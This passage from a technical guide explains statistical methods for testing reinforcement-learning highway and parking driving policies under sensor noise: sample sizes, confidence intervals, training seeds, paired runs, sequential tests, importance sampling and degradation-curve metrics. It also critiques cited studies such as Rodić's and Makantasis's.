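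The autoregressive process should generate the error, as in the code, not the estimated position itself. The formula in Turlej's thesis pulls the estimate towards the true value, which makes it lag behind a moving car. With a pull of 0.5 per second, a gap closing at 3 m/s would be estimated as about 6 metres too long, even without random noise.

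## How many episodes and training runs a test needs

Turlej's 100 episodes per test were enough to separate failure rates of 3% and 84%, but not 2% and 7%. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) report in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* that researchers who test robots on real hardware can often run only 10 to 60 trials per setting, because someone has to reset the scene each time. A simulator can reset the scene automatically, so testers can run more episodes, but they still have to decide how many are enough.

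### What ten episodes can show

A policy that collides in 26% of noisy episodes has a 5% chance of driving ten of them without a collision. Ten collision-free episodes therefore rule out only collision rates above 26% with 95% confidence. A hundred collision-free episodes rule out rates above 3%.

Comparing two crash rates is harder than estimating one. Suppose a policy crashes in one of ten clean episodes and four of ten noisy ones. Fisher's exact test gives a probability of 0.30 that chance alone would split the five crashes at least this unevenly between two groups of ten. That is far above the usual threshold of 0.05, so this fourfold increase is weak evidence that the noise did any harm.

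Ten episodes can also be too few to detect real harm. If noise doubles the true collision rate from 10% to 20%, a test with ten episodes per condition will show no increase in collisions about 38% of the time. In about 16% of all such tests, the policy will crash less often with noise than without it.

### Intervals and sample sizes

A collision rate needs a confidence interval. For x crashes in n independent episodes, the exact binomial interval, also known as the Clopper-Pearson interval, runs from p_L to p_U, where

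P(X ≥ x | p_L) = 0.025 and P(X ≤ x | p_U) = 0.025

X is the number of crashes in n episodes at the given crash rate. The probability of x or more crashes at the lower limit is 2.5%, as is the probability of x or fewer at the upper limit. One crash in ten episodes gives an interval from 0.3% to 44.5%, and four in ten gives 12% to 74%.

With no crashes, the lower limit is zero and the 95% one-sided upper limit has a simple formula:

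p_U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation, known as the rule of three, gives an upper limit of 10% on the failure rate after 30 episodes with no failures. The exact limit is 9.5%. With no failures in 30 starts, Sabaa and Emam (2026), in *Closing the Regenerative-Energy Gap in Learned Path Following*, can therefore rule out failure rates above about 10%, if the starts count as independent.

The Python library SciPy calculates all of these:

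```python
from scipy.stats import binomtest, fisher_exact

binomtest(1, 10).proportion_ci(0.95, method="exact")    # 0.3% to 44.5%
binomtest(0, 100, alternative="less").proportion_ci()   # 0 to 3.0%
fisher_exact([[1, 9], [4, 6]])                          # p = 0.30
```

To plan a comparison, the tester picks the smallest increase worth detecting, from p₁ to p₂, and calculates the number of episodes per condition:

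n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level. The 0.84 gives a power of 80%, so the test detects a real increase of this size four times out of five. Fisher's test is stricter and needs about 10% more episodes.

| Clean collision rate | Noisy collision rate | Episodes per condition |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 60 |
| 10% | 20% | 200 |
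| 5% | 10% | 430 |
| 2% | 4% | 1,140 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,320 |

Good policies need larger tests, because each halving of the failure rate without noise roughly doubles the number of episodes needed to detect a doubling of that rate. Small effects require even more episodes. In Cui and colleagues' experiment, Plan-R1's collision rate rose from 12.83% without noise to 19.87% at the highest noise level, an increase that takes about 430 episodes per condition to detect. At the lowest noise level it rose only to 13.71%, which would take about 23,000 episodes per condition to detect.

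To certify a policy rather than compare two conditions, a tester can set a maximum failure rate and require a run of episodes without a failure. In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) required 99% confidence that a policy violated its safety limits in at most 1% of scenarios. By the exact formula, that takes 459 scenarios without a violation.

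Their own policies passed on two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and flying a quadrotor. Policies from four variants of a standard reinforcement learning algorithm all failed, with violations in about 3% to 54% of scenarios. These failures were not visible in the learning curves, because all four variants had converged to similar average returns.

When a policy failed, Curcio and colleagues retrained it on the failed scenarios and restarted the verification with new ones. A noise test needs new episodes after each repair too, because the episodes that guided a repair can't show that it worked. Repeated attempts also weaken the guarantee. A policy with a violation rate just above 1% has about a 1% chance of passing such a test, so the chance that at least one of ten such policies passes is nearly 10%.

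### A worked case with no collisions

*Deep Reinforcement-Learning-Based Driving Policy for Autonomous Road Vehicles* (Makantasis, Kontorinaki and Nikolos, 2019) describes a highway policy trained with a variant of DQN and tested in SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator. The policy chose one high-level action per second, as a highway-env policy does. The researchers shifted the observed positions of other cars by up to ±5% or ±10% of their distance, so a car 50 metres away could appear up to 2.5 or 5 metres out of place. They ran 100 one-minute scenarios for each error size, with both perfect and imperfect drivers in the other cars, and saw no collisions.

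By the rule of three, 100 such scenarios without a collision are compatible with a collision rate of up to 3% per minute of driving, or about one collision every half hour. If the noise had raised the true rate from zero to 1%, a set of 100 scenarios would still have had no collisions 37% of the time. The results table has four rows, one for each combination of error size and driver type. If each row had its own 100 scenarios, the upper limit on the average rate across all four is 0.75%.

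The more serious problem is that the noise tests kept safety rules switched on. If the car was closing in too fast on the one ahead, the rules overrode the policy and braked as hard as possible until the speeds matched. They also blocked lane changes in front of a faster car. With these rules and exact measurements, the car had no collisions either. Without the rules, it crashed in 2% to 4% of scenarios, even though a simpler filter still blocked lane changes that would cause an immediate crash.

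The noise result therefore describes the policy and the rules together. The researchers would have needed noisy runs without the rules to learn how noise affects the policy alone. Detecting a doubling from a clean rate of 2% would have taken about 1,140 scenarios per condition. Even the difference between 2% with perfect drivers and 4% with imperfect drivers in the same traffic could easily be due to chance (p = 0.68).

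Average speed is slightly more informative. With ±10% errors and perfect drivers, it was 19.65 m/s, compared with 19.87 m/s with exact measurements. This drop of 0.22 m/s isn't much larger than the 0.13 m/s drop from adding trucks, buses and motorcycles, which Makantasis and colleagues attributed mainly to random differences between scenarios. Without standard errors, a reader can't tell whether the noise caused the larger drop.

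### Noise draws, traffic and training seeds

Results vary from episode to episode partly because of the noise draw, which determines whether a large error comes at a harmless moment or a critical one. They also vary with the traffic seed, which sets where the other cars start and how they drive, and with the policy's own actions if it samples them at random. Results vary between training runs because the training seed determines which policy the tester gets.

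Each new episode should normally have both new traffic and new noise. A hundred noise draws with the same traffic seed give a precise collision rate for one scene and say little about any other. With m traffic seeds and r noise draws for each, the variance of the average is

V_traffic/m + V_noise/(mr)

For a fixed total of mr episodes, r = 1 gives the smallest variance. Repeated noise draws make sense when the tester has only a few recorded scenes, or wants to find the scenes in which a small error is dangerous.

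Training seeds need separate treatment. If a tester trains S policies and runs each for n episodes, the squared standard error of the average is

V_training/S + V_episode/(Sn)

More episodes per policy reduce only the second term. Suppose policies from different training seeds have an average collision rate of 15% under noise, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between policies:

| Training seeds | Episodes per policy | Total episodes | Standard error |
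|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 | 5.6 points |
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 5.0 points |
| 5 | 40 | 200 | 3.4 points |
| 5 | 200 | 1,000 | 2.5 points |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 1.6 points |

Five policies with 40 episodes each give a better estimate of a training method's performance than one policy with 10,000. A common mistake is to pool the episodes of all policies and treat them as independent. With five policies and 200 episodes each, pooling gives a standard error of 1.1 points instead of the correct 2.5.

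A company that wants to use one specific policy needs to test it over many episodes, and other training seeds are irrelevant. A researcher who claims that a training method produces robust policies needs many training runs, because even a large number of episodes from a single policy cannot show how the next run would turn out.

### Comparisons based on a few training runs

Training takes a lot of computation, so most studies repeat it only a few times. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues found that three to ten runs were the norm. On Atari 100k, a set of video games with limited training, reliable comparisons required 50 to 100 runs.

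Three training runs give only a rough estimate of a method's mean collision rate. If the standard deviation between policies is 5 percentage points, the usual t-based 95% interval is about ±12 points with three training seeds, ±6 with five (the number Rodić used for each training method) and ±3.6 with ten. These figures hold only if the tester has measured each policy's collision rate exactly.

To calculate a 95% bootstrap interval, the tester draws runs at random from the existing ones, with replacement, until the sample is as large as the original set, then averages it. The tester repeats this many times and takes the middle 95% of the averages. This method doesn't require assuming a shape for the distribution. However, three runs allow only ten different combinations, and Agarwal and colleagues found that intervals from so few runs are too narrow.

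"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" recommends the interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarters of the results and averages the rest. It is less sensitive to a single lucky run than the ordinary mean, but it suits a safety test badly because the worst quarter may contain the failures the tester is looking for.

Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) give an example of such failures in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They ran PPO and a second algorithm, SAC, 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks. On one task, swinging a pendulum upright, 30% of the PPO runs failed. The interquartile mean of those 100 runs would include only five of the 30 failures. If the true failure rate is 30%, a study with three training seeds has a 34% chance of having no failures, and one with five seeds has a 17% chance.

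The range of one standard deviation on either side of the mean also missed the failed pendulum runs. The standard error shows the spread even less well, because it shrinks as runs are added, however much the policies differ. Tanaka and Mahmood recommend the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile. Five or ten runs are too few to estimate those percentiles well, so a small study should plot each policy as its own point.

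The 30% figure is based on average return during training, so it does not apply to a finished driving policy under noise. The general problem still applies, because one training run can produce a policy that tolerates noise and the next can produce one that doesn't.

A tester can run the policy from each training seed with and without noise, calculate the change in its collision rate, and then average the changes across seeds. Comparing each policy with itself partly cancels differences in general driving ability, leaving mainly the differences in how the policies respond to noise.

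### Choosing which checkpoint to test

A training run produces a long series of policies, and researchers save some of them as checkpoints. Performance can rise and fall repeatedly during training. Researchers usually choose either the last policy or the best of those evaluated at regular intervals. In *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026) studied both choices on standard simulated control tasks and found that either could be considerably worse than the best policy the run had produced.

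Picking the best checkpoint can also make the clean baseline in a noise test too low. Suppose a run has 20 checkpoints, all with a true collision rate of 10%, and the tester tries each one on 20 clean episodes. There is a 93% chance that at least one of them has no collisions. If the tester uses that checkpoint's 0% as the baseline and then measures 10% in new noisy episodes, the noise appears to cause every crash even though it had no effect. Selecting the checkpoint by its noisy episodes instead makes the noise look less harmful than it is.

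Echevarrieta and colleagues recommend choosing the policy on separate validation episodes and limiting the computing time this takes. For a noise test, the tester should then measure both the clean and the noisy rate on new traffic seeds. The selection rule should be the same for every training method. Agarwal and colleagues warn that comparisons become misleading when some researchers report a run's maximum score and others don't.

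### Paired runs on the same traffic

The tester can run each traffic seed twice, once with noise and once without. Some scenes are hard for any policy, and pairing removes much of the variation in difficulty from the comparison. The noise wrapper above allows such pairs if every episode has a fixed seed. Keswani and Bhattacharyya similarly ran both versions of each algorithm on the same 1,000 scenes in their clean comparisons.

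With crashes as the outcome, the useful information is in the pairs where only one of the two drives crashed. Suppose 200 pairs give these results:

| | Noisy drive crashed | Noisy drive did not crash |
|---|---|---|
| Clean drive crashed | 15 | 5 |
| Clean drive did not crash | 25 | 155 |

The collision rate rises from 10% to 20%. Fisher's test, which does not use the pairing, gives p = 0.008. McNemar's test uses only the 30 pairs with different outcomes and calculates the probability that a fair coin would split them at least as unevenly as 25 to 5. In SciPy, `binomtest(25, 30)` gives p = 0.0003.

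The benefit of pairing depends on how often the same scenes cause a crash with and without noise. To detect an increase in crash rate from 10% to 20%, an unpaired test needs about 200 episodes per condition. A paired test needs about 155 pairs if half of the clean crashes also happen with noise, and about 80 if all of them do. If the outcomes are unrelated, it needs about 200 pairs, which is no more episodes than the unpaired test.

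For speed or return, the variance of the difference between two paired drives is

2V(1 − r)

where V is the variance of a single drive, assumed equal in both conditions, and r is the correlation between the two drives. A correlation of 0.5 halves the number of episodes needed, and one of 0.8 reduces it to a fifth.

Two paired drives stay identical until the policy first chooses a different action. The ego vehicle then moves differently, the other drivers respond to it, and the two scenes diverge. If noise changes 1% of a policy's decisions, about 67% of 40-decision episodes stay identical throughout, compared with only 13% if it changes 5%. Pairing therefore helps most at low noise levels, where the effects are small and a tester would otherwise need the most episodes.

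After the drives diverge, they still share a starting layout and driver habits, so some correlation usually remains. A crash that depends mainly on the starting layout stays comparable for longer than one that depends on a chance encounter 30 seconds later.

### Several noise levels and early stopping

Comparing five noise levels with the same clean baseline gives five chances of a false alarm. If the noise had no effect and the comparisons were independent, at least one would be significant at the 5% level 23% of the time. The shared baseline makes the comparisons correlated, so the actual figure is somewhat lower.

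The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons, giving 1% for five noise levels. Detecting an increase from 10% to 20% then takes about 290 episodes per condition instead of 200. The tester can avoid these extra episodes by choosing one noise level in advance as the main comparison and reporting the others only descriptively. The tester can also fit a single trend across all the levels, for example with logistic regression, to test whether crashes become more common as σ rises.

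Adding episodes after an inconclusive result creates a similar problem. If a tester runs five equal batches and applies an ordinary 5% test after each one, the overall chance of a false alarm is about 14%. Tests designed for repeated checks avoid this. Snyder and colleagues developed one such test, STEP, for outcomes that are either success or failure. It can compare two policies, or one policy under two sets of conditions, such as with and without added noise. STEP needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier tests of this kind.

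A second method, N-SCORE, also handles returns and partial scores. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, describe it as a running total of evidence, which starts at 1 and changes after every pair of episodes. For a noise test, the rule is

X_new = X_old × [1 + ξ(r_noisy − r_clean)]

Here r is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, and ξ is a number between 0 and 1 computed only from earlier episodes. With ξ = 0.5, a crash in the noisy drive alone multiplies the evidence X by 1.5, and a crash in the clean drive alone halves it. The tester can stop and conclude that noise does harm once X reaches 20. If noise does no harm, X does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20.

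On five simulated robot tasks, a fixed plan required 2,000 trials, while STEP needed 1,280 using only success or failure and N-SCORE needed 598 using partial credit for completed steps. N-SCORE needed 1,488 trials when it used only success or failure, so most of its reduction came from the more detailed score. A driving test could give partial credit based on the share of the episode completed before a crash, or on the highway-v0 return divided by its maximum of 40.

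The number of episodes needed also varied widely with the task. N-SCORE separated two reinforcement learning policies after 8 episodes each on a simulated running robot, but needed 267 on a simpler balancing task where the policies performed more alike. The guarantee depends on independent episodes drawn under the same conditions, so the tester cannot switch to denser traffic halfway through. For highway-env, where episodes run quickly, a fixed number chosen in advance is usually simpler. Early stopping is more useful in a slow 3D simulator or with a real car.

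### Rare collisions

Running more episodes becomes impractical when collisions are very rare. To estimate a collision rate p with a standard error of 10% of its value, a tester needs about 100/p episodes, which is a million episodes for a rate of one collision per 10,000 episodes.

Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in *Driving to Safety* that autonomous vehicles would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. The lower end of this range follows from the rule of three. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles at the time, so showing a rate no higher than that would take about 275 million miles without a death. In highway-v0, where a full episode at 25 m/s covers a kilometre, this distance would take about 440 million episodes, and they would measure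 simulated collisions rather than deaths.

Kalra and Paddock's calculation uses only the miles driven. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 post on a mailing list for safety engineers, objects that nobody would develop an autonomous vehicle without precautions that already give some confidence in it. Suppose a policy's collision rate is either 0.1% or 1% per episode. A hundred episodes without a collision raise the probability of the lower rate from 50% to 71%, or from 90% to 96%. The evidence is the same in both cases, but the conclusion depends heavily on the starting confidence. The post also accepts that strong claims remain hard to prove either way.

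Importance sampling reduces the number of episodes by making dangerous events more common and then correcting for it. The tester draws the noise from a different distribution q instead of the intended distribution f, and gives every crash a weight:

estimated rate = (1/n) × Σ (crash × f(noise)/q(noise))

Suppose a policy crashes only if one particular distance error exceeds 4σ, which happens about 3 times in 100,000. Ordinary sampling needs about 3.2 million episodes to estimate the crash rate with a relative standard error of 10%. If the tester draws that error from a Gaussian centred on 4σ instead of zero, half the episodes end in a crash, each with a very small weight. About 450 episodes then give the same precision.

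The method fails if the tester changes too much at once, because an episode's weight is the product of the weights of all its noise values. If the noise affects four channels for each of four other vehicles, a highway episode with 40 decisions has 640 noise values. Increasing σ by only 10% for all of them makes the weights so uneven that about 18,000 episodes have an effective sample size of one. The tester therefore has to limit the changes to the few moments when the noise matters.

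In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) applied this principle to traffic instead of sensor noise. They trained the surrounding vehicles to create dangerous situations more often, while keeping the estimated crash rate unbiased. According to Michigan Engineering (2023), they trained the networks that chose the vehicles' manoeuvres only on safety-critical data. This made the evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary driving.

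An unbiased method can still give a badly wrong answer in a single test. If q rarely produces one type of crash, the tester may see none of them, and the estimate will be too low with a misleadingly small standard error. Comparing the method with ordinary sampling at a higher noise level, where both can measure the crash rate, would expose some of these errors.

### What to report

A reader needs at least the following to judge the result of a noise test:

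- The number of episodes and crashes at each noise level, as counts, with the episode length and the number of decisions per second.
- A 95% interval for every rate, and the method used to calculate it.
- The number of training seeds, with a separate result for each policy.
- The rule for choosing the checkpoint, and whether the test episodes were new.
- Whether the clean and noisy runs shared traffic seeds. If so, how many pairs crashed only with noise and how many only without it.
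- The number of noise levels and policies compared, which comparison was the main one, and when the tester decided to stop.
- Any safety rules or action filters that were active, with results without them if possible.
- Average speed and return alongside the collision rate.
- Any episodes left out of the results, and why.

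## Reading the results when noise rises

Most testers report a noise test as a degradation curve, which plots a performance measure, often the average return, against the noise level σ. The return can fall because the policy crashes, drives more slowly, or chooses actions that no longer depend on the traffic. Rodić's bachelor thesis at Delft University of Technology is a useful example because it follows the usual design and contains enough numbers to check.

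Rodić compared four kinds of PPO policy:

- Plain PPO sees only the current observation and trains on exact data.
- Recurrent PPO adds an LSTM, a network layer that carries information from one decision to the next.
- Noisy-PPO is plain PPO trained with Gaussian noise.
- Recurrent-Noisy PPO has both the memory and the training noise.

Rodić ran all five policies of each kind for 100 episodes at each of six noise levels, from σ = 0 to σ = 0.5. In highway-fast-v0, plain PPO's average return fell from about 30 to 10. Recurrent PPO started lower and fell less steeply. Noisy-PPO still earned more than 18 at σ = 0.5, and Recurrent-Noisy PPO scored about the same.

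### What a return of 18 means

With the default ranges, σ = 0.5 is an error of 100 metres in x, 6 metres in y and 40 m/s in speed. A car 30 metres ahead appears to be behind the ego vehicle in 38% of readings, close to the 50% expected by chance. A car in the ego vehicle's own lane appears more than half a lane to one side in 74% of readings. The policy gets almost no usable information about the traffic, so its score mostly reflects how it drives without that information.

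Readers also can't learn much about crashes from the average return. With the Farama Foundation's default rewards, a 30-second drive without a crash earns at least 20. An average of 18 therefore means that at least 10% of drives ended in a crash, and possibly all of them did. Plain PPO's average of 10 means that at least 50% did. Rodić's abstract lists success rate as a measure, but the results section gives only returns and summaries of them, so readers can't narrow these ranges.

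The average length of a drive is easier to estimate. At a reward of 0.67 to 1 per second, Noisy-PPO's return of 18 at σ = 0.5 takes about 18 to 27 seconds, and plain PPO's return of 10 takes about 10 to 15. These ranges don't overlap, so Noisy-PPO survived longer on average at that noise level.

A policy that ignores its observation could score higher than Noisy-PPO at this noise level. If it always chooses SLOWER, the car settles at 20 m/s and earns 20 to 22 in a drive without a crash. It would match Noisy-PPO's score of 18 even if one drive in ten ended in an immediate crash. Noisy-PPO's result is therefore weak evidence that it can drive with noisy sensors.

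These calculations assume the default time limit, which plain PPO's score of 30 without noise makes somewhat doubtful. The maximum return in highway-fast-v0 is 30, and a car that starts at 25 m/s cannot quite reach it. Rodić may have rounded up a slightly lower value, or the episodes may have been longer. *Evaluating the Robustness of DQN and QR-DQN in Traffic Simulation* (Toadere, 2025), a thesis with the same supervisors, reports average returns of up to 32.6 in a modified highway-fast-v0. An episode of 30 one-second decisions could not produce a return that high. If Rodić's episodes lasted 40 seconds, a return of 18 would mean that at least a third of drives ended in a crash.

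### Conflicting statements in the thesis

The thesis selects a training noise of 0.1 in its tuning experiment but lists 0.2 in its final training settings, and its description of the method has only the placeholder "[e.g., 0.1]". The test at σ = 0.2 therefore either matches the training noise or doubles it.

It is also unclear which kind of policy did best, because Rodić's accounts conflict. In the conclusion, Noisy-PPO has the highest robustness score in both test environments, highway-env and the simple task CartPole. In the results section, Recurrent PPO leads on CartPole and Recurrent-Noisy PPO leads on the highway. Rodić attributes the largest gains to the combination of memory and noise in the thesis abstract, but to noise alone in the university repository's abstract. Readers can settle the question with the raw results, which Rodić published.

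Rodić concludes that both kinds of noise-trained policy make significant gains at every noise level, but the tables of significance tests compare only Recurrent PPO with plain PPO. On the highway, Recurrent PPO earned 4.9 points less than plain PPO at σ = 0.1 and 6.3 less at σ = 0.2, but 2.1 to 4.2 more from σ = 0.3 upwards. Memory therefore lowered the return with position errors of 20 and 40 metres, and raised it only at 60 metres or more.

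### The area under the degradation curve

Rodić summarises each curve with a single number, the normalised area under the degradation curve (AUDC). With μ(σ) for the average return at noise level σ, and noise levels from 0 to σ_max, it is

AUDC = ∫ μ(σ) dσ / (σ_max × μ(0))

The integral is the area under the curve, and the denominator is what that area would be if the return never fell. A policy unaffected by noise scores 1, and one whose return falls linearly from 30 to 10 scores 0.67.

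Testers measure the return at only a few levels, so they have to approximate the integral. Rodić's formula for M levels is

AUDC ≈ (1 / (M μ(0))) × Σ μ(σ_j) Δσ

where Δσ is the distance between levels. The factor Δσ should not be there, because dividing by M already turns the sum into an average. With six levels 0.1 apart, a policy that noise does not affect would score 0.1 instead of 1. Rodić reports a score of 0.80 for one policy, so the software probably used a correct version. In Python, a tester can calculate the area with the trapezoidal rule:

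```python
audc = np.trapezoid(mean_return, sigmas) / (sigmas[-1] * mean_return[0])
```

A bigger problem is that AUDC divides by each policy's own score without noise. Suppose that as noise rises, policy A's return falls steadily from 28 to 14, while policy B's falls steadily from 16 to 14. A is better than B at every noise level except the highest, where they tie. But A's AUDC is 0.75 and B's is 0.94, because B lost a smaller fraction of its noise-free return.

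In Rodić's CartPole test, the policy balances a pole on a cart and can earn up to 500 points. Without noise, Recurrent PPO earned 229 points less than plain PPO, and across all six noise levels the differences in the significance table average 91 points less. Recurrent PPO still had the highest AUDC of the four. On the highway, it had a visibly higher AUDC than plain PPO, although its return was lower without noise and averaged 0.3 points lower from σ = 0.1 to 0.5.

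Dividing every policy's area by the same number, such as the highest possible return, avoids this distortion. Collision rates have the opposite problem. A policy whose collision rate rises from 1% to 3% looks worse in relative terms than one whose rate rises from 20% to 30%, although it is safer at both noise levels.

The AUDC also depends on the range of noise levels. With levels up to 0.5, four-fifths of the range lies above σ = 0.1, where position errors exceed 20 metres. A policy can gain a lot of area there without improving at realistic levels. A tester can instead set a maximum collision rate in advance and report the highest noise level at which the confidence interval for the collision rate lies entirely below that maximum, provided that all lower levels pass too.

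### Return, collisions, speed and progress

Even without noise, policies with similar returns can differ greatly in safety. Toadere tested DQN and QR-DQN, a variant that learns the whole range of possible returns, with five training seeds and 1,000 episodes per policy. On a three-lane road, ordinary QR-DQN had an average return of 31.2 and a more cautious version had 31.4, but their collision rates were 15.4% and 5.7%. In dense traffic, policies with returns of 15 to 17 had collision rates of 81% to 87%. Traffic density is a different disturbance from noise, but the figures suggest that a policy with a return of 18 can have a collision rate far above the 10% minimum.

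Judged by average return alone, a fast policy that sometimes crashes can rank above a slower one that never does. Suppose one policy earns a reward of 0.95 per second in 30-second episodes but crashes halfway through 20% of them. Its average return is about 25.7. A policy that earns 0.80 per second and never crashes has a return of 24.

The reward in highway-env also has no term for following distance. The Farama Foundation left it out deliberately, so that safe distances would emerge from the need to avoid collisions. Noise could therefore halve the distance to the car ahead without affecting the return until a crash happens. Recording the smallest true gap in each episode, calculated from the simulator's state without noise, would reveal this.

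Several measures together narrow down the cause of a change:

| Change as σ rises | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| More collisions at the same speed | The policy misjudges the traffic |
| Lower return and speed, same collision rate | The policy drives more slowly |
| Same return, more collisions | Faster driving makes up for the lost time |
| Fewer collisions, much less distance covered | The policy stops or barely moves |

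The collision rate per episode can fall only because the car covers less road. Suppose a policy drives at 30 m/s without noise and crashes in 12% of its drives, but slows to 20 m/s with noise and crashes in 10%. A full 30-second drive covers 900 metres without noise and 600 metres with it. If we ignore that crashes cut some drives short, the rate rises from 0.13 to 0.17 collisions per kilometre.

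Average speed can also be misleading. If half the drives go at 30 m/s and crash after five seconds, and the other half go at 20 m/s for the full 30 seconds, the average over all driving time is 21.4 m/s, while the average of the drives' individual speeds is 25 m/s. If noise causes more early crashes among fast drives, the average over all driving time falls even if no drive becomes slower.

Cui and colleagues reported both completion and collisions in their noise test. REINS's completion score was at least 0.987 out of 1 at every noise level, so it did not keep its collision rate low by stopping. They attribute its tolerance of noise to safety margins in its thresholds and to simulating several steps ahead before each action.

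### A parking policy that stood still

A policy that can stop may appear safer as noise increases. In *Robustness Verification of a Reinforcement Learning-based Agent for Automated Car Parking*, Bellotti, Berta and colleagues (2024) tested a policy that parks a car in the CARLA simulator. It receives 61 lidar distances and some readings from the car, with the last five observations stacked together. It sets the throttle, brake, steering and direction of travel five times a second. It had parked successfully in 96% of attempts.

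The researchers took three situations from successful drives, each with other vehicles close by, and defined two dangerous outputs for each. With a car on either side of the parking space, for example, one dangerous output was at least 90% throttle with a sharp left turn. Without noise, the policy produced none of the six dangerous outputs. The researchers then added noise to the lidar readings and repeated each test 1,000 times at each noise level.

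In almost every test, dangerous outputs became more common at low and moderate noise levels, then less common at high ones. In the test for sharp left turns, they reached 11% and began to fall at a σ of about 0.6 on a scale from −1 to 1. At high noise levels, the policy often kept the car stationary. Bellotti and colleagues argue that heavy collision penalties in training taught the policy to move only when it was safe. They add that the system could prompt the driver to take over while the car is stationary.

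This was an open-loop check, because each run asked for a single decision and the car never moved. The researchers used Marabou, a tool that can prove statements about every input within a range, but they gave it individual inputs. The check therefore amounts to running the network once on each input and comparing its output with the limits. The results cover only three situations, so they are weak evidence about other parking spaces. The limits were also so narrow that an output with 85% throttle and the same sharp turn would not have counted as dangerous.

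A single decision to stay still does not mean the car will remain stationary. If the policy chose to stay still in 80% of decisions, and each decision were independent, the car would have a 67% chance of receiving at least one command to move within a second. Stacked observations overlap, which makes consecutive decisions more alike, so only a closed-loop test can show what the car would do.

The policy may also be responding to impossible inputs rather than to uncertainty. Gaussian noise with a large σ pushes many readings outside the valid range of −1 to 1, and the car stood still more often once σ exceeded 1. Under pixel noise, which replaces some readings with wrong values inside that range, the car stood still in about half of the runs and never in more than 60%. A real lidar has a fixed range, so clipping the noisy readings would show whether the policy still stops when every input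 is possible. Repeating the test with other training seeds would show whether the training method consistently produces this behavior or whether it is specific to one network.

Standing still is often acceptable in a car park, where other cars move slowly, but dangerous on a motorway. A driver approaching a stationary car at 30 m/s needs about 105 metres to stop, assuming a one-second reaction time and braking at 6 m/s². Stopping is also unsafe on a railway crossing, in the middle of an intersection or in the path of a reversing lorry. Even in a car park, the system must distinguish a stop caused by bad sensor data from an ordinary one before it can ask the driver for help.

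The standard highway-v0 task cannot show this behaviour because SLOWER never sets a target speed below 20 m/s. A policy that falls back on SLOWER there is choosing the closest available action.

### Training with noise

Noise in training can make a policy tolerate the same noise in a test, but the tolerance may end just above the trained level. Sabaa and Emam trained a PPO policy to steer a simulated electric car along a curved path at up to 8 m/s. One of the five training phases added Gaussian noise with σ = 0.02 to the normalised observation. They then tested one trained policy with five noise draws at each level and measured its typical distance from the path:

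| σ in the test | Error in lateral position | Error in heading | Distance from the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0° | 0.31 m |
| 0.01 | 5 cm | 1.8° | 0.31 m |
| 0.02 (as in training) | 10 cm | 3.6° | 0.37 m |
| 0.05 | 25 cm | 9° | 1.55 m |
| 0.1 | 50 cm | 18° | 2.02 m |

At σ = 0.05, the distance from the path is already five times as large as without noise, so the sharp change happens somewhere between 0.02 and 0.05, although Sabaa and Emam write that performance degrades sharply only beyond 0.05. They also suggest that noise may have improved the policy slightly at σ = 0.01, but the difference in distance, 0.308 metres instead of 0.314, is smaller than the variation between noise draws.

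The missing noise levels matter because real sensor errors fall among them. Sabaa and Emam give the lateral error of corrected satellite positioning as 0.1 to 0.2 metres, or about 0.036 on the normalised scale, which is almost twice the training level. The heading errors they give, 1 to 3 degrees, are below the training level. Because the test applies one σ to the whole observation, it cannot show whether position or heading noise caused the failure. Runs at σ = 0.03 and 0.04, and runs with noise in one channel at a time, would help to identify the cause.

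A simplified example shows why a trained level can become a limit. Suppose the distance to the car ahead averages 50 metres with a standard deviation of 20 metres, and each reading has Gaussian noise with σ = 20 metres. If the distances are also Gaussian, the best estimate from one reading r is

estimate = 50 + [20² / (20² + 20²)] × (r − 50)

A reading of 20 metres gives an estimate of 35 metres, because half of the deviation from the 50-metre average is probably noise. Training with noise rewards a policy for discounting its readings in a similar way. If the test has less noise than the training, the policy may discount them too much and treat a car 20 metres ahead as if it were 35 metres ahead. If the test has more noise, the policy may rely on its readings too much.

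Matching the training and test noise therefore changes what a good result means:

| Training | Test | What a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Exact data | Gaussian noise | The policy tolerates errors that were absent from its training |
| Gaussian noise | The same noise | The training worked for this kind and size of error |
| Gaussian noise | Stronger Gaussian noise | The tolerance extends to larger errors of the same kind |
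| Gaussian noise | Lasting errors or missed objects | The tolerance extends to other kinds of error |

A policy that tolerates one kind of error may not tolerate another, as Turlej found with persistent errors. A tester should train policies at several noise levels and test each policy at every level, including zero. The results at zero noise show whether training with noise made ordinary driving worse.

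Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, used a much broader mixture. They trained a single policy in a simulator called GIGAFLOW, where it controlled all the road users and drove 1.6 billion kilometres in total. The training included several kinds of uncertainty:

- Noise affected each car's information about its own state and the way its movements unfolded. The researchers do not give a σ.
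- Half of the lane points and 40% of the road-edge points were missing at random.
- Each driver saw at most the 20 nearest road users.
- Up to 5% of drivers occasionally could not see other vehicles, and up to 10% braked suddenly for no reason.

The usual highway-env test has no inattentive drivers. In GIGAFLOW, the policy had to learn to avoid drivers who might not react to it.

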